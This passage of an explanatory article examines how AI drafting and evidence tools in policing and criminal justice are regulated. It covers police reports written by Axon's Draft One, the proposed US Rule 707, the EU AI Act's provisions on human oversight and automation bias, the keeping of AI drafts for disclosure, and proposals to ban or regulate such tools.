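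The county's prosecutors had already sent police a disclosure template in which the officer states that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" and that all the facts came from the officer's own investigation. An officer who used it for a Draft One report would be giving the court a false description of how the report was written, because Draft One writes the first narrative from the body-camera audio. The statement could be true of a program that corrects grammar.

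Federal judges are considering proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which a judicial committee published for comment in August 2025. It would cover machine-generated evidence that a party offers at trial without an expert witness. The party would have to meet the same reliability standard as for expert testimony, including sufficient data and a reliable method properly applied. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. Because of the steps required to adopt a federal rule, it could not take effect before December 2027.

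The rule would help a defendant challenge an AI translation or an enhanced video, but it wouldn't address Ferguson's concern. The Federal Rules of Evidence mostly do not apply to arrest warrants, preliminary hearings or bail, where an officer's narrative has the most influence.

### Europe's rule on automation bias

The European Union's AI Act sets conditions for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, including systems that police or prosecutors use "to evaluate the reliability of evidence" when investigating or prosecuting crimes. The Act does not apply to police forces in England and Wales.

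A tool that scores a witness's credibility is clearly on that list, and one that flags contradictions between interviews probably is too. A program that only turns an interview into a chronological statement may not be. The Act also exempts some systems that do a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person's assessment. A supplier could argue that a case summary is only preparation, but the experiments on anchoring are a reason to reject that argument, because a summary can change a reader's conclusion without evaluating anything.

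Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. Police who use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

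The Act is unusual in naming the problem, but making people aware of it is a weak remedy. The doctors in Pakistan did much worse with flawed advice despite their training in AI. The Act requires suppliers to test the accuracy of their systems but does not expressly require anyone to test how accurate people are when they use them. Its most specific check covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though member states can waive this for law enforcement if they consider it disproportionate.

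These duties do not yet bind police forces. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Parliament and the member states then agreed changes in 2026 that moved the date for this group of systems to 2 December 2027. Since February 2025, however, the law has prohibited using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime.

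### Should police keep every draft?

The best argument for keeping a full record comes from *R v FGD*, a rape trial that a judge halted because the complainant had rehearsed with AI. Lady Justice May reversed that ruling and ordered a retrial. The Law Gazette reports her reasoning that witness training is dangerous partly because it happens in private, so nobody can find out exactly what the trainer suggested. In this case, the whole exchange was on the complainant's phone, and the jury could see all of it. The complainant had also recorded her main evidence soon after going to the police.

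The same reasoning applies to a draft statement. If the defence has the recording, the prompt, the first draft and the signed version, it can check whether the software added anything and, if so, show the jury what. The Court of Appeal suggested in that case that police chiefs, prosecutors and the committee that writes criminal procedure rules consider how to regulate AI. They could sensibly start with rules on keeping these records.

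Police object to the work involved, which the Hertfordshire evaluators also noted. If a force drafts 20,000 statements a year with AI, and a disclosure officer takes three minutes to list and describe each extra draft, the task takes 1,000 hours a year. The software could fill in the entry automatically, since it has the time of the draft and the source recording, but a person would still have to decide whether each draft meets the disclosure test.

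In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, reported that Axon had designed Draft One not to store the original draft, and quoted an Axon manager who said the company wanted to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for its customers. Not storing the draft saves the police work, but it deprives the defence of evidence and leaves the force unable to find out how often its tool is wrong.

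The objection on behalf of witnesses is more serious. Suppose the first draft of the woman's statement says that her former partner brought the bottle with him, and she has the line removed before signing. At trial, his barrister asks why her account changed. She can answer that she never said it, but the jury may remember the question better. Fear of such questioning could deter witnesses who are already reluctant.

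California's law deals with part of this by providing that a draft is not the officer's statement. That protects an officer who edits a report, but not a witness like the woman in the English case. English lawyers may cross-examine witnesses on their earlier written statements, but a draft that she neither wrote nor approved is arguably not her statement. No English court appears to have decided the point.

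Drafts can still be relevant. If she read the false line about the bottle before correcting a different one, it may have altered her memory, and the defence would have good reason to ask about it. The fairest arrangement is probably to label every draft as machine-written and keep the recording of her interview for as long as the draft, so that the prosecution can play her actual words. If she gave her account over an unrecorded phone call, nobody can establish exactly what she said, which is a reason not to use a drafting tool for such calls.

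Saving every prompt, every model output and the signed version would be enough to show what the officer asked for and what the software contributed. Forces need not save each keystroke.

### Banning some uses or regulating them

Canadian academics Tandeep Sidhu and Christopher Schneider want police in Canada to stop using AI altogether. In Police Professional's *AI-powered policing is endangering public trust* (2026), they argue that the justice system, unlike other users of AI, can take away people's freedom. They say human error, misconduct and bias already cause miscarriages of justice and are hard to control, so the state should not add another cause. They also point out that people filmed by a body camera cannot opt out of having their words fed into AI, and that some forces won't discuss their policies.

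Their most serious example is a Tennessee grandmother who spent more than five months in custody after police in North Dakota misidentified her using facial recognition. Most of their cases involve faces or images, so their argument is weaker for summaries and drafts. They also don't compare AI with the officers it would assist, and a ban would be a mistake for any task that officers do worse without it.

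Some prosecutors have chosen a narrower ban. In 2024 the prosecutor's office for King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept report narratives written with AI, partly because an officer could certify a false statement under penalty of perjury. If the Manchester trial's finding that drafting tools save no measurable time is correct, police lose little under this ban, whereas a ban on using AI to search 800 hours of footage would lose them evidence that nobody would otherwise see.

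One argument for regulated use is that officers without an approved tool may turn to public ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* notes that some already use free public services, which may learn from what one person enters and later reveal it to another. Police departments can buy systems with better data protection. An approved tool can also save every prompt, whereas the force has no record of what an officer types into a chatbot on their own phone. These benefits depend on enforceable regulation. Liberty, a British civil liberties group, argues that voluntary transparency and oversight are failing and that forces cannot keep "marking their own homework".

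English civil courts may soon have a partial ban too. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026) reports that a working group of the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, considered whether existing safeguards such as statements of truth and cross-examination were enough. In October the council recommended that witnesses of fact declare that AI had not generated or influenced the content of their evidence, Закон і Бізнес reports. For criminal cases, Dolan and Hill suggest adding a similar confirmation to the statement of truth, or requiring people to disclose their use of AI.

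A witness knows whether she used a chatbot, so a declaration about that would be useful. She will find it harder to tell whether the chatbot influenced her. Shoppers in the experiment by Wang and colleagues often misjudged what had influenced them, and a witness who had read a chatbot's draft of her evidence could in good faith sign a declaration about its influence and be wrong.
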